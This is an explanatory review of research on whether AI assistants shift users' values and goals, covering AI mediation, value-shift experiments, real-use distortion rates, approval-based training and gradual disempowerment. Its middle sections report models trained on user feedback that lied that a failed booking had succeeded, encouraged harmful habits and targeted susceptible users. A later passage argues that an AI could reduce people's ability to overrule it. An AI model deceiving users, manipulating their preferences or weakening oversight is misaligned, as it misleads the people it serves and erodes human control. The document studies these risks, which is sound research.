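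*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK and compared the system with people acting as mediators. Participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and fairer. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that they preferred the AI's statement more than 56% of the time. The AI produced its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

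Groups were less divided after the process than before. The first statements gave majority and minority views weight roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more. Participants almost never reported feeling pressured to adopt a view. This makes it less likely that the AI produced agreement just by siding with the majority.

The groups had at most five members. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a thousand drivers into a hundred tables of ten. The system would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each group of ten tables, and finally for all ten groups together. People could inspect the statement at every stage, which would be much easier than checking one summary of a thousand opinions. But this remains a proposal, and repeated merging could leave only bland statements that nobody objects to.

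### Objections to AI mediation

Some critics object to the aim of maximising agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that this aim rests on a misreading of Habermas, who did not think that discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of training data, goal and voting rule each build in a view of what discussion is for. If the road charge would hurt one group badly, a clear account of the disagreement might be more useful than a sentence everyone can accept. Tessler and colleagues reply that such a system could also produce statements of the form "we agree on X but disagree on Y".

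People may also not want an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a second study, which found that information about AI can make certain groups significantly less willing to take part. If those people stay away, the statement will represent only those who took part, even if the system treats them fairly.

Mediation also still takes effort from participants. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI can combine thousands of opinions, but people have to write them, read the results and come back as the discussion develops. The paper therefore proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This could include people who don't have time to take part, but their representatives might misunderstand them. It might also lose one of the benefits of the original experiments, in which people became less divided after taking part themselves, because someone whose representative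 reaches a compromise may not change their own opinion.

### Agreeing on a text and acting on it

A group can endorse a statement without solving its collective action problem. Suppose all thousand drivers approve the statement "375 of us should take road B each day". The next morning, each of the 375 could still save almost five minutes by taking road A.

Tessler and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine's statements as proposals for people to discuss, not as binding decisions. They use "common ground" to mean something that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it deeply. Even a policy that people support in principle may fail if they don't trust one another to carry it out. The machine may do little to build that trust, because participants communicate only through it.

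People may also behave differently when the outcome affects them. The system relies on people describing their opinions sincerely, but a driver who wants to keep road A free could write a more extreme opinion to pull the statement toward that position. Tessler and colleagues say it is still unclear whether people would take part in good faith when real political decisions depend on the result.

To change what happens on the road, the drivers would have to agree on who collects the charge, how much it is, where the money goes and what happens to people who don't pay. Those details may be much harder to agree on than the sentence.

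## Evidence that assistants shift values and goals

Goals usually take months or years to change, and much else happens in the meantime. Suppose the nurse starts the year wanting to run a department within ten years and ends it wanting part-time work near her parents. During that year she talked to an assistant about her job nearly every week, got a new manager, turned forty and watched her father fall ill. She may not know which of these changed her mind. If each step felt like common sense, she may not even notice how much her goals have changed.

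Unlike an earnings forecast, a goal also can't be checked against a correct answer. Nobody can look up whether the nurse should want to run a department, so a change in that goal could be a mistake or a sign of growing wiser.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also describes practical obstacles. Controlled studies typically last only weeks because people drop out of longer ones. Participants who know that researchers will read their chats may use an assistant differently. Records of ordinary use cover longer periods, but companies hold most of these records, which can't show what caused a change.

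Most researchers have therefore studied things that change faster than goals but help to determine them, such as value priorities and moral judgements.

### How psychologists measure values

In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, values are broad aims that apply across many situations. Most people care about nearly all of them to some degree, so the theory focuses on how much weight a person gives each one relative to the others. The current version arranges 19 values, in four groups, around a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

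| Group | Examples | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence, new experiences | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, tradition | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Caring for others, fairness | Social |

A questionnaire called the PVQ-RR measures these values with 57 short portraits of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to form their own views. Respondents rate how much each portrait resembles them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3, so researchers compare each person's ratings with one another.

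One way to do this is to subtract the average rating of the social portraits from the average rating of the personal ones. If the nurse averages 4.1 on the personal portraits and 4.5 on the social ones, her score is −0.4, which means she gives somewhat more weight to social values.

### Values after a neutral conversation

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) used this score to test whether an assistant can shift people's priorities without arguing for anything. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for three strangers. Each stranger had posted a real dilemma online that set their own interests against other people's. One had been offered a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but their partner liked the city where they lived. After each piece of advice, participants completed a different third of the questionnaire.

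Only the second dilemma involved AI. The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to discuss it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. They instructed each model to be a "thinking partner" that helped people reason but never recommended a choice. The instructions didn't mention any values. The other 50 people, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words that restated the considerations already in the post.

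The people who chatted moved towards personal focus compared with those who only read. The difference was 0.43 points (0.51 SD) with ChatGPT, 0.38 (0.46 SD) with Claude and 0.31 (0.37 SD) with Gemini. Most of the change came from people giving more weight to self-enhancement values such as achievement. They didn't rate concern for others much lower than before. Their opinions of the AI didn't predict how far they moved.

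By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with AI, the difference had disappeared. The groups that had chatted shifted back by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the control group moved 0.11 points towards personal focus. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small lasting shift.

People in the control group also saw AI-written text under the same label, wrote about the same dilemmas and answered the same questions, so none of these can explain the difference between the groups. But the chats took about four minutes longer than the reading and made people put their thoughts into words. The models could also raise new points, which the fixed text was written to avoid. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

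The study also can't show whether the effect is specific to AI, because nobody discussed the dilemma with another person. A friend helping someone think through a stranger's problem might also focus on what the stranger stands to gain. Rahman and colleagues suggest a different explanation, based on earlier tests which found that language models tend to express values common in Western, educated and rich countries, where people give more weight to personal focus.

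Even a brief shift can matter if someone makes a decision before it fades. If the nurse accepts the job right after such a conversation, she will still be under contract when her priorities change back.

### Moral judgements two weeks later

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a longer-lasting effect when a chatbot did take a side. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep.

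After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change their judgement without telling them. It argued for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each act again straight after the chat, and 47 of them rated the acts again about two weeks later.

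| What the chatbot did | Average rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about a neutral topic (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The change in judgements lasted, although the further shift after the first day could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that people hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

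Some of the change in ratings might have happened without persuasion. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time. The neutral condition mixes high and low ratings, so these changes would largely cancel out in its average. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this explanation. But participants had only 13 seconds for the first rating, and five minutes of thinking about the act might have softened a snap judgement even without the chatbot's arguments. A chatbot that discussed the same act without taking a side would have been a better comparison.

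The title also goes beyond what the experiment measured. The chatbot changed people's judgments of particular acts and had an inconsistent effect on how much punishment they thought the wrongdoer deserved. These effects seem narrower than a change in moral values.

This difference may explain why the verdicts lasted while the value priorities did not. Participants in Hong Kong judged the same acts again, so they could draw on an argument or a conclusion they remembered. If the nurse decides that the manager was only being loyal to family, she can recall that two weeks later without weighing the case again. In the study of value priorities, participants faced a new dilemma and a new set of portraits. A conversation about a job offer may make someone think about achievement for a while, until the next problem brings up other concerns.

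The two experiments also differ in that one chatbot was told to persuade people and the other was told not to. Changes in value priorities can also outlast a single task. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, designed to make people care more about others, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. To separate these explanations, researchers could persuade people about one act and then ask them about a new one that involves the same value.

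### Distortion in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They had an AI system rate the conversations for distortion of users' beliefs, value judgements and actions. Because conversations rarely show what a user truly values or does next, the main ratings cover only potential distortion, meaning that the conversation could distort one of these. The researchers separately counted signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

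| What the conversation could distort | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms that technical glitches prove someone is stalking the user | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Claude calls the user's partner "toxic" and says to end the relationship | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Claude writes message after message to a romantic interest, and the user sends them as they are | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

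The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential, so it is not a share of the column before it.

Each severe form occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would still mean 76,000 conversations daily. Potential distortion is not necessarily harmful, since someone who asks for a break-up message and sends it unchanged may have said exactly what they meant.

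Actual distortion probably happens more often than its signs indicate, because users may never notice it or may not return to tell the assistant. The empty cell for value judgements is therefore hard to interpret, since a person who has adopted Claude's view of their partner may think of it as their own.

In the clearest cases of harm, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it. They came back upset and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These people acted against their values, but their regret suggests that their values had not changed.

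Personal topics carried the most risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those on health. Fewer than 1% of software development conversations did, though they made up about 40% of the total.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the increase. But the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, if Claude made fewer plain mistakes, users would have rated fewer conversations because of them, and personal conversations would have made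 up more of the sample. Signs of actual distortion rose in the summer and then fell.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but it was well below average when there were signs that they had judged or acted against their own values. This pattern would be expected if people object mainly to the distortions they notice, and it could be a problem for developers who train assistants on such ratings.

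The researchers argue that small distortions could add up, because someone who acts on them may end up in a job or relationship that doesn't suit them. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they examined each conversation separately and so couldn't follow a person from one month to the next.

### Studies of what people pursue

Two randomised experiments come closer to testing people's real goals. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) asked 517 employed adults in the UK and the US to set three career goals for the coming month. Some first talked for about 22 minutes with Leon, a career coach based on Claude. Others answered written questions on the same subjects, and a control group only typed in their goals. Two weeks later, 323 people who had passed the attention checks rated their progress.

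| | Leon | Written questions | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after two weeks (1 to 7) | 3.45 | 3.34 | 3.02 |
| How specific the goals were (0 to 4) | 2.04 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

People who talked to Leon reported more progress than those without help, but not significantly more than those who answered the written questions. Those who talked to Leon also felt more accountable to someone for their progress. Leon clearly changed how people worded their goals and may have drawn out a broader range, including some outside work. But the three groups felt about equally that the goals were their own. This is mildly reassuring, although people might also feel that a goal was their own when an assistant had suggested it.

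An assistant can also make people less sure of their plans. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations from a trial in which young American adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some talked to GPT-4o, while others answered nearly the same questions in a written journal. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, the GPT-4o group ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them. A month later, they were exploring a somewhat wider range of careers than the journal group.

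The transcripts suggest one possible reason. People using the journal were asked for each decision once, but GPT-4o almost always asked again when people hesitated, and the commitments it got that way were the most weakly worded. People who received more requests to decide also reported more doubt at the end, about a quarter of an SD more for each additional SD of requests. The requests may not have caused the doubt, though, because indecisive people would have received more of them anyway. GPT-4o praised people in about half of its messages, despite an instruction not to validate everything they said, but Nepal and colleagues found no link between praise and any outcome.

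It is unclear whether this trial's result was bad. The programme was meant to help people commit to a path, and GPT-4o did slightly worse at this than a journal. But a 25-year-old who becomes less sure of a career plan may have avoided a mistake.

These experiments followed people for two weeks and one month, which is too short to show whether assistants change long-term goals. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) covers a year, but it examines whether people's reasons for using AI predict problematic use later, not what they went on to pursue. No published study appears to have tracked people's education, careers or relationships over many months to find out whether an assistant changed their aims.

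A study of whether assistants change people's goals would have to be large. Suppose 20% of people change their career plans within two years anyway, and one version of an assistant raises that to 23%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 2,900 people in each group still responding after two years. They could hardly keep a control group away from AI for that long, so they would probably have to compare two versions of an assistant. They would also need to record people's goals at the start and later ask those who had changed them whether they were glad they had.

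## Why an assistant trained on approval might change what its user wants

Nobody has shown that assistants change people's long-term goals, but there is a theoretical reason to think that some training methods would encourage it. The argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards an assistant for replies that people approve of.
2. What people approve of depends on what they want.
3. Conversations can change what people want.
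4. An assistant can therefore earn more reward by moving its user towards wants that are easier to satisfy.

If replies that nudge people towards easier goals get more approval, training will make such replies more common. This can happen without anyone intending it or the assistant planning it.

The first two steps of the argument are fairly safe. The third is well supported for attitudes and judgements of particular acts, but much less so for goals. The fourth holds only if the person whose wants have changed is the one giving approval, and if training counts approval given after the change. Developers have traditionally paid raters to judge replies, and changing the nurse's goals doesn't change those raters' judgements. The argument is stronger when a company trains its assistant on its own users' reactions.

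### A ten-week example

Suppose the nurse wants to run a department one day and asks her assistant each week for help with a management course. The course is hard, and she gives the assistant 6 points of approval a week. The assistant could instead encourage her to settle into her present job and enjoy her evenings. She would give it only 2 points in the first week, while she was still coming round to the idea. After that, she would want this life and the assistant could easily help her with it, so she would give it 9 points a week.

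| Weeks counted | Approval for helping with the course | Approval for promoting the easier goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 18 | 20 |
| 10 | 60 | 83 |

Training favours helping her with the course if it counts only the first week or two, but favours changing her goal if it counts three weeks or more. But by her original preferences, each week on the easier goal is worth only 1 point, so the ten weeks are worth 10 points instead of 60.

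Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal version of this problem. At each step t, the world is in a state sₜ, the person has preferences θₜ, and the AI takes an action aₜ. The action affects both the next state and the person's next preferences, θₜ₊₁. If the person rates each step by the preferences they have at the time, the AI's total reward is:

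Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

People's preferences change, but most training methods assume that θ is fixed. An AI would gain nothing by trying to influence a fixed θ, but when θ depends on earlier actions, changing the person becomes another way to raise the total. A method that ignores this can reward an AI for influencing people without its developers realising. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, changing the person earns more reward in total over a long enough period. The nurse example meets this condition, with 9 points against 6.

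Counting only short-term approval doesn't solve the problem, because some kinds of influence win approval immediately and do their damage later. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces trust next month, so a system that counts only today's clicks will keep choosing such headlines.

The example also assumes that one week of encouragement changes the nurse's goal for at least nine more. If her old goal kept coming back, so that her ratings alternated between 2 and 9, the assistant would earn 55 points over ten weeks, fewer than it would by helping with the course. Much of the persuasion researchers have measured fades within weeks or months, so the incentive to change a user's goal may be weaker in practice than in the model.

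### Models trained on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained directly on users' reactions. They started with a small Llama model that had ordinary safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the Llama model's replies a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on those ratings.

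The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, it tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.

The model could also learn to single out users who rewarded harmful encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users did so, it identified them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not change, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the problem.

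The researchers' two remedies only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of the trip.

These results show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but they provide little evidence that it changes users' goals. In most settings, the model either pleased users who already wanted something harmful or hid a failure from users. The closest case to changing what someone wants involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave them a good experience if they went ahead, which raised their later ratings, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues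 call this set-up unrealistic. Training also took only one or two exchanges into account, because it became unstable over longer periods, so nobody has tested anything like the ten-week strategy.

The models date from 2024, and later evidence is mixed. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave higher scores to replies with more potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found no clear rise in sycophancy across models released since 2024.

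Two findings about what users like also seem to conflict. Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval for potentially disempowering conversations, while Conlon and Schwardmann found slightly lower demand for a more sycophantic chatbot. The first finding comes from voluntary ratings people gave their own conversations, which were often personal, and the second from a randomised experiment on small decisions. Both could be true if people welcome a firm verdict on their partner but not flattery about an investment. Neither study tested whether people approve more of an assistant after it has changed what they want, which is the most important step here.

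### Good advice changes people too

Teachers, friends and therapists also change what people want, often for the better. A pupil who dreads the piano may come to love it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. People work out what they want partly by trying things and talking about them, and don't have a complete set of preferences for an assistant to discover.

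We can't answer this objection with the ten-week numbers, because the approval scores could have been exactly the same if the nurse had wanted to spend her evenings gambling and the assistant had interested her in the piano. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that changing the story in one of their examples, while keeping the mathematics the same, can make a sinister influence look welcome.

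The problem is that approval is a poor guide to which changes are good, not that the nurse's goal changed. A teacher may also want to be popular, but usually has other aims, such as getting the pupil to play well, and will risk annoying the pupil to achieve them. An assistant trained on approval alone would help the pupil through the difficult months only if enough approval came later and training counted it. A widely used assistant could also push millions of people in the same direction, whereas teachers and friends differ from one another.

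### Tests for acceptable change

If some changes are welcome, a developer needs a way to tell them from the others.

The simplest test is to judge outcomes by the person's **original preferences**. The easier goal then loses by 60 points to 10, but an assistant that follows this test can also keep people in views they would outgrow. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when his therapy chatbot learns his preferences, so the chatbot goes on encouraging those patterns. Following the original preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

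**Later approval** avoids both problems but gives the assistant far too much freedom. The nurse, judging by her new preferences, would value all ten weeks on the easier goal at 9 points each, or 90 in total. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant soothes her worries about her health until she is happy eating badly. She ends up truly satisfied, although she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

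A stricter test would require **approval after informed reflection**. The nurse would learn how the assistant had steered her, hear the case for the course again and have time to think. Kanwal and Tran propose a similar limit: people shouldn't look back and wish for a different path that was readily available. Their formula uses the person's final preferences, so on its own it would have the same weakness as later approval, but they combine it with limits on manipulation and false beliefs. Even full reflection may not be enough, because the nurse might sincerely endorse either life after thinking it over. An assistant could then steer her to whichever one was easier to satisfy and still pass the test.

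The last test requires a **fair process**, with true and balanced information, no hidden aims and a real chance to disagree. Its great advantage is that nobody has to decide which preferences are right. But suppose the assistant raises the nurse's career only on evenings when she is exhausted. Each conversation could be honest and balanced, yet together they might lead her to decide against the course. Someone would have to examine a whole year of conversations to notice this.

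Carroll and colleagues also consider a rule that allows a behaviour only if it is at least as good as having no AI under every set of preferences the person might come to have. This rule is very safe, but Kanwal and Tran object that it would often require the assistant to do nothing. For example, the original Alice and the later Alice disagree about nearly every meal.

Requiring both a fair process and informed approval seems more promising than relying on any one test. If the nurse learned during her reflection that the assistant had always chosen the evenings when she was most tired, she might well withdraw her approval. People also manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of which changes are good, and Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that assistants could too.

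### Designs that might protect people's goals

One approach is to help people think about what they want before an assistant acts on it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that asks people to critique a few examples of an AI agent's behaviour. It then suggests which features they seem to care about, offers some they may have overlooked, and asks whether these matter. In one of two studies, 21 people judged whether an agent in a simulated orchard was behaving respectfully. In the other, nine people decided what a driverless car should do when any choice would hurt someone.

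The system predicted people's later judgements more accurately than a version without the reflective questions (68% compared with 59% in the orchard, and 65% compared with 53% with the car). However, its suggestions led several people to change their idea of respect. That may have been an improvement, but it shows that a tool for discovering someone's values can also alter them. An assistant that asked the nurse reflective questions could still steer her by choosing which possibilities to mention.

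A company could also ask users months later whether they are glad they took the assistant's advice. This would help identify advice that people come to regret, such as advice to send an angry message. But using those answers as the training reward could make the nurse's problem worse. Asked only in week ten, she would give the assistant 9 points if it had changed her goal and 6 if it had helped with the course. It is therefore safer for the company to use later satisfaction to check an assistant than to train it, and the check is more informative if the company also has a record of what the person wanted at the start.

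The third approach is to set explicit limits on influence. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow written rules, gives an example in a model answer, where AI provides relevant information and respects people's agency "rather than attempting to persuade or influence behavior". Taken literally, this limit would stop an assistant from helping someone who has asked for encouragement to give up smoking. A narrower rule could allow persuasion towards goals the user has chosen and forbid unrequested attempts to replace them.

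Kanwal and Tran would build numerical limits into the training. One limit would cap the conflict that an assistant creates between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values. If the easier goal left the nurse relaxed each evening but increasingly at odds with her idea of herself as a leader, the conflict score would rise. But an assistant would have to infer her wants, goals, identity and values from her messages, and someone would have to decide how much conflict is too much. A person who is rethinking their life may need to go through a lot of it.

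These designs would work better together, since explicit limits could restrain an assistant during training, and later interviews could reveal what the limits had missed. Relying on one filter is risky, because the model in the booking experiment learned a subtler way around the filter. No study appears to have tested whether any of these designs protects people's long-term goals.

### Gradual loss of human influence

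*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from individuals to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work and thinking. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them educated and productive, while one that depends on oil revenue has less. If AI does most of the work, institutions everywhere will have less reason to serve people, even if no AI seeks power and each one does what its developers intended.

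The argument applies to the nurse's problem through its claims about culture, which shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI could create and spread ideas without that limit. Assistants trained on approval could be one way this happens, but the wider argument doesn't depend on them because it rests mainly on the loss of human work.

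These systems can correct one another, as when governments regulate companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between them can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money to sway both governments and public opinion. If governments supported people who no longer had jobs, those people would depend on the state more and have less power over it.

The weakest premise is probably that everyone would lose influence, including the people who own and control AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that owners would still receive income from their property and could spend it on the culture they wanted. Leaders could ask truthful AI where events were heading, and would have strong reason to prevent their own loss of control. On this view, the more likely dangers are that AI won't do what people want or that a few people will hold power. The nurse, who owns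 no AI company, could still lose influence in the second case.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies and countries that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that don't, so even leaders who see the danger may feel unable to stop. The surrounding culture also shapes what leaders want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself sketches a version in which companies sell assistants that subtly flatter their users, and people come to prefer assistants that play down the danger. This is the ten-week example at the scale of a society. It would require large, lasting changes in what people want, which nobody has yet observed.

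People might also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out protest, political conflict and changes of mind. A slow decline would give people time to organise, but they would have to do so while they could still make others listen.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to examine what happens when AI no longer needs people. Suppose people need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and that this share is also enough to sustain the work AI needs from them. If the AI doesn't care about people and they can't penalize it, both sides can gain from a deal only while AI working alone produces less than 80% of what it produces with human help. Above that level, the AI would do better by working alone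 and keeping everything.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI trying to maximise human welfare could rationally reduce people's ability to overrule it, even without competition.

Mohseni's model includes the assumption that AI will depend less on people as it improves, but that dependence might not end if new kinds of work for people keep appearing.
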